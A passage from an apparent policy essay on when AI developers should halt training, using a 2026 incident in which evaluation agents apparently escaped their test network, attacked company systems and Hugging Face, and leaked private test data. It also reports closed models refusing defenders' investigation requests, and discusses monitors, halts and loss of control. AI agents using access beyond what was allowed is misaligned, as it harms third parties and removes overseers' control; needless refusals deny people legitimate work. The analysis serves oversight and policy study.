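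- Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to test, while others are so high that they miss moderate but real harm.
- They expect an event with a beginning and an end, so they miss continuous harm across a large population.

The remedy for the first fault is a short list of events that start a response without proof of harm: a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft or escape of its weights, or the developer losing control of it. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. At OpenAI, a trigger for loss of control could have applied by 27 June, when staff confirmed that agents were moving through the company's network.

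The second remedy is to combine incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules already require of financial firms. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) suggests grouping two incidents if the same specific safeguard would have detected or prevented both. General advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count as a safeguard. By this test, the breaches during Irregular's evaluations were one failure repeated at several companies, since a properly sealed network would have prevented them all. This shared failure is a better reason to stop all such evaluations than any single breach.

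The financial rules also suggest a middle course on thresholds. They use levels a firm can measure, such as a disruption lasting more than 24 hours or affecting more than 100,000 clients.

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring continuous harm the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and report abnormal changes. This could have helped detect GPT-4o's effect on users in crisis sooner. But if OpenAI had set the baseline after releasing the model, a steady level of harm would have looked normal. A change in who uses ChatGPT could also raise the figures even if the model stayed the same.

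The evidence for these criteria is limited because the researchers tested their own framework on only ten incidents. They accept that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. They report that the deepfake and mental health cases passed the severity test, but also that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. The criteria are meant for deciding when governments should coordinate, and a false alarm there does much less harm than an unnecessary halt.

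### What other industries do with near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Near misses greatly outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study it cites, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

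Near misses therefore provide useful early information, but they are too frequent to trigger disruptive halts. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during about six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, or roughly one every day or two. If each had halted all the company's training for a week, Anthropic would have trained almost nothing during that period.

People also need to feel safe reporting near misses. Aviation's confidential system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes the names. The regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. A railway system modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would take part as willingly as airlines, because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even basic technical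 data.

Reporting an incident is risky if the report could stop a company's training. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems succeed both at learning from incidents and at holding companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reporting. One answer is to run a confidential system for near misses of every kind and a compulsory one for a short list of events serious enough to trigger a halt. But a regulator might learn of a dangerous pattern from the confidential reports and be unable to act on it.

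The short list would need careful wording. Some American states required companies to report data breaches unless the stolen data was encrypted, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. Where states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

A trigger could also discourage testing, since a company has a reason to test less if an accident during a test can stop its training. After the Hugging Face breach, Beth Barnes of METR argued that OpenAI deserved credit for testing models with reduced safeguards, because a company could easily avoid the risk by not looking for dangerous abilities. A rule that also required the tests would prevent companies from cutting back on them.

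### When the clock starts

Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, but a halt can begin before anyone is sure what has happened, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts. This shortens the time to decide, and work stops while the evidence is still unclear. If a halt requires proof of the cause, there will be few false alarms, but the halt can't begin until the whole detection lag has passed.

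The amount of work lost to false alarms depends on how much training each alert stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor raises 50 serious alerts a month and one is real. If each alert stops one run for two hours, false alarms lose 98 hours of work on single runs. If each alert stops all frontier training for two weeks, training never restarts. An automatic stop should therefore be short and narrow, and a wider halt should require more evidence.

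Governments can decide faster if they prepare in advance. Otherwise, officials would have to find the legal power and draft the order while the developer kept training. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots*, a post written soon after ChatGPT's success, called for governments to be ready to respond "quickly and decisively".

### What the halt covers

The scope of a halt doesn't shorten the lag, but it determines how much the lag matters.

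| What stops | What it can reach | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model at fault | The newest model only if that model caused the harm | Other models may have the same fault |
| Its derivatives | Copies and retrained versions | Somebody has to find every saved version |
| Successors | Any model at least as capable, if the order defines them that way | May stop a safer replacement |
| Training | Models that are unfinished or not yet begun | Leaves computers idle and finished models in use |
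| Internal use | Finished models that customers have never seen | Slows research, including safety work, and is hard to check |
| Release | New models on their way to customers | Can leave the faulty model on sale |

"Successor" and "similar model" need definitions, since developers choose what to call their models. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models' architecture, size, training data or computing power, but don't say how similar the models must be. A definition based on capability is easier to apply to a successor with a new design, but it may miss a weaker model that learned the same harmful behavior in the same training environment. An order could therefore cover both models with similar capabilities and models trained in the same environment.

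A halt that blocks only new releases is the easiest to enforce but the least likely to reach the newest model. It can also keep a faulty model in service, as the GPT-4o case showed. Any halt that covers updates needs an exception for repairs, or customers will be left with the fault that triggered the halt.

Developers can make stopping training less disruptive by planning for it. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice that companies should decide beforehand how else they could use their computers during a pause, and should avoid promising release dates.

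### Whether other developers stop

If only one company stops, a competitor may already have a more capable model. Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, estimates that removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10 per cent, because he expects its researchers to move to competitors and its suppliers to find other customers. He thinks progress might speed up if the leading project gained people and computers. He would rather a safety-conscious company kept competing and pressed for everyone to slow down together.

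The figure is his own guess, and it measures the speed of the whole industry. A halt at one company can still stop that company's models from causing damage. In July, OpenAI didn't need its competitors' agreement to shut down agents that were attacking its own systems.

A wider halt needs a way to tell competitors what happened. The developer can tell them directly, publish the incident, or inform a third party, such as an auditor, which then tells them. An auditor that already works for several developers could do this within a day. Irregular was in a similar position in 2026. A shared trigger also stops companies that have done nothing wrong. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this doesn't establish that the same experts would support a pause over a fault in a competitor's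 model.

The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Alexander, argues that American law could fairly easily settle the competition among American companies, but that competition between the United States and China needs a treaty and a way to check that both sides comply.

A halt cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. Alaga and Schuett therefore want companies in their scheme to keep the weights of frontier models private and offer access through their own servers. In August OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities involved in the breach. If that is right, there is only a limited time in which a halt could cover every model with those abilities.

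Keeping weights private also hinders defenders. Hugging Face said that leading closed models had refused to help it investigate the attack because their safeguards misclassified its requests as hacking, so it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Alexander accepts this account but points out that GLM-5.2 analysed the attack afterwards and didn't stop it.

### Checking a halt and ending it

Training a frontier model occupies many computers for weeks, which gives an inspector something to look for. Hashim says companies such as Lucid are developing technology to check that nobody is training above an agreed size. Internal use is harder to verify, because a finished model can run on the same kind of machines that serve customers. A developer could truthfully report that training had stopped while its staff used an unreleased model every day.

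Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and an auditor or regulator with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Permanent inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, could also shorten the detection lag. But these measures would give more people access to valuable secrets and require the developer to spend time answering questions.

The rule for ending a halt determines whether work resumes before the fault is fixed. With a fixed end date, developers know how long the halt will last, but the repairs may not be ready by then. Requiring models to pass a safety test avoids this problem but could keep them idle for a long time if nobody agrees on what counts as passing. In the legally binding version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the regulator decides whether work can resume, based on an auditor's recommendation. Alaga and Schuett expect competitors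 to ask to resume before the developer whose model failed, which seems fair if those competitors can show that their models and systems don't have the fault.

Letting the developer decide is quicker but exposes the decision to commercial pressure. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that OpenAI slowed only selected high-risk training and testing in August, while it faced a possible stock market listing and growing competition.

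### The debate over warning shots

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for an event alarming enough to change what people do while there is still time to prevent something worse. OpenAI used the phrase for the Hugging Face breach. Whether a harm-based halt can work depends partly on whether such events persuade people to act.

Governments may trust real damage more than test results. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes the view that much stronger action must wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", specific enough to write useful rules. Alexander thinks most people refuse to accept an obvious problem until it happens, which he finds both depressing and a cause for optimism. By the time he wrote, soon after the breach, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing The Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort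 to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The timing suggests that the breach helped, although the concerns behind the letter were older.

Nate Soares, president of MIRI, a research institute that wants a halt to frontier AI, had argued the opposite in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He regarded COVID-19 as a practice run, after which governments still had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although few people had a financial interest in it. AI has far more money behind it, so he expected governments to do worse with AI.

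One commenter on the post lists threats that led to sensible, or at least strong, government action, such as the 9/11 attacks and the Y2K bug. Another points out that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. These replies show that failure isn't certain, but they give less reason to expect a well-aimed halt, since a strong response can still target the wrong thing. A third commenter suggests that a warning shot might make companies slow down even if governments did nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026, though only for weeks at a time and only for some of their work.

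*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post by supporters of an immediate halt, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to produce an adequate response. The event has to be likely, early enough, emotionally striking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable policy has to be ready. A pandemic started with AI's help might fail because nobody could prove where it came from, and a cyberattack might mainly increase demand for AI defences. The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that meets the conditions, so governments should act now.

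The Hugging Face breach met some of these conditions. It was sudden, and investigators established the cause within days. Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". But it hurt nobody, and a mild first case can reassure people. Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for reasoning this way, comparing this to concluding that a hurricane is harmless because its first cloud brought only light rain.

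A trigger agreed in advance would provide a workable policy. Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a warning shot works when people already knew that such an event would prove the danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see from it what to do next. A written trigger could meet all three conditions for officials, because it would name the event and the response beforehand. It might also help with a problem described by a commenter on her post, that people learn to ignore warnings when nothing bad follows immediately. OpenAI's staff did much the same when they let the test continue on 27 June.

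Timing is a more serious difficulty. In the discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, Charbel-Raphaël suspects that a strong warning shot would require a model able to copy itself and adapt outside its developer's control. By then it might be too late to stop. He cites a study in which sceptics expected to raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent, even after AI had killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. If so, waiting for more harm would gain little support and give developers more time to build stronger successors. An early trigger based on smaller incidents avoids some of this delay, but it has to be in place before most people are convinced.

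It is also uncertain how much an incident reveals about the next model. The July evidence suggests that models can share faults. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced one of the research model's exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. A relative of Astra also attacked OpenAI's systems. An incident involving an older model could therefore justify stopping and checking newer ones.

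But the researcher Buck Shlegeris suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training, in which case the breach would be weak evidence about whether such training works. OpenAI had not clarified this when he wrote. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, so it may have been a poor guide to how ordinary products behave. The most convincing shared fault was outside the models, in the badly protected server that both exploited. A halt can address that fault by stopping everything that depends on the server.

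Successors can also fail in ways that their predecessors did not, as OpenAI's long-running model did. If a halt ended once the old fault was repaired, the developer would miss a new one, so it would have to test the successor for more than the failure that started the halt.

### Three halts applied to 20 July 2026

The table compares three halts that a regulator with full legal powers could have ordered on the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face: a halt on all developers' releases, a halt on training and use of the research model's family, and a halt on all developers' frontier training.

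| Model on 20 July | Releases only | One model family | All frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model that led the breach | Continues, since OpenAI never planned to release it | Stops once OpenAI finds every version | Training stops, but tests can continue |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stays on sale | Stays on sale | Stays on sale |
| Relative of Astra | Continues | Continues | Any training stops, but tests can continue |
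| Astra | Training continues, but release has to wait | Continues | Training stops |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Staff keep access | Staff keep access, unless it belongs to the same family | Staff keep access |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Cannot go on sale | Continues | Any remaining training stops, but staff can use it |

The release-only halt would not have affected the attack. It would have delayed Astra's release only if it had lasted more than 45 days, because OpenAI didn't begin releasing the model until 3 September. In the meantime, OpenAI could have kept training Astra, widening the successor gap.

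The halt on one family would have stopped the main attacker at little commercial cost, and OpenAI soon halted that family voluntarily. But such an order alone would have left the relative of Astra running a day after that model attacked OpenAI's systems.

The halt on all frontier training would have affected models furthest in the future. It would have interrupted Astra and postponed OpenAI's larger planned runs. If it had lasted into the autumn, it would also have delayed Anthropic's Models 3 and 4. On 20 July, Anthropic could have objected that it was being stopped because of OpenAI's mistake. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three breaches by its own models, which would have weakened that objection.

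Yet the agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so an order that covered only training would have let the same kind of test continue. OpenAI's first pause in July covered tests too. Combined with a halt on training, that pause would have interrupted Astra's development and stopped both models that were attacking other systems. The regulator would still have needed OpenAI to say where all of its models were running.
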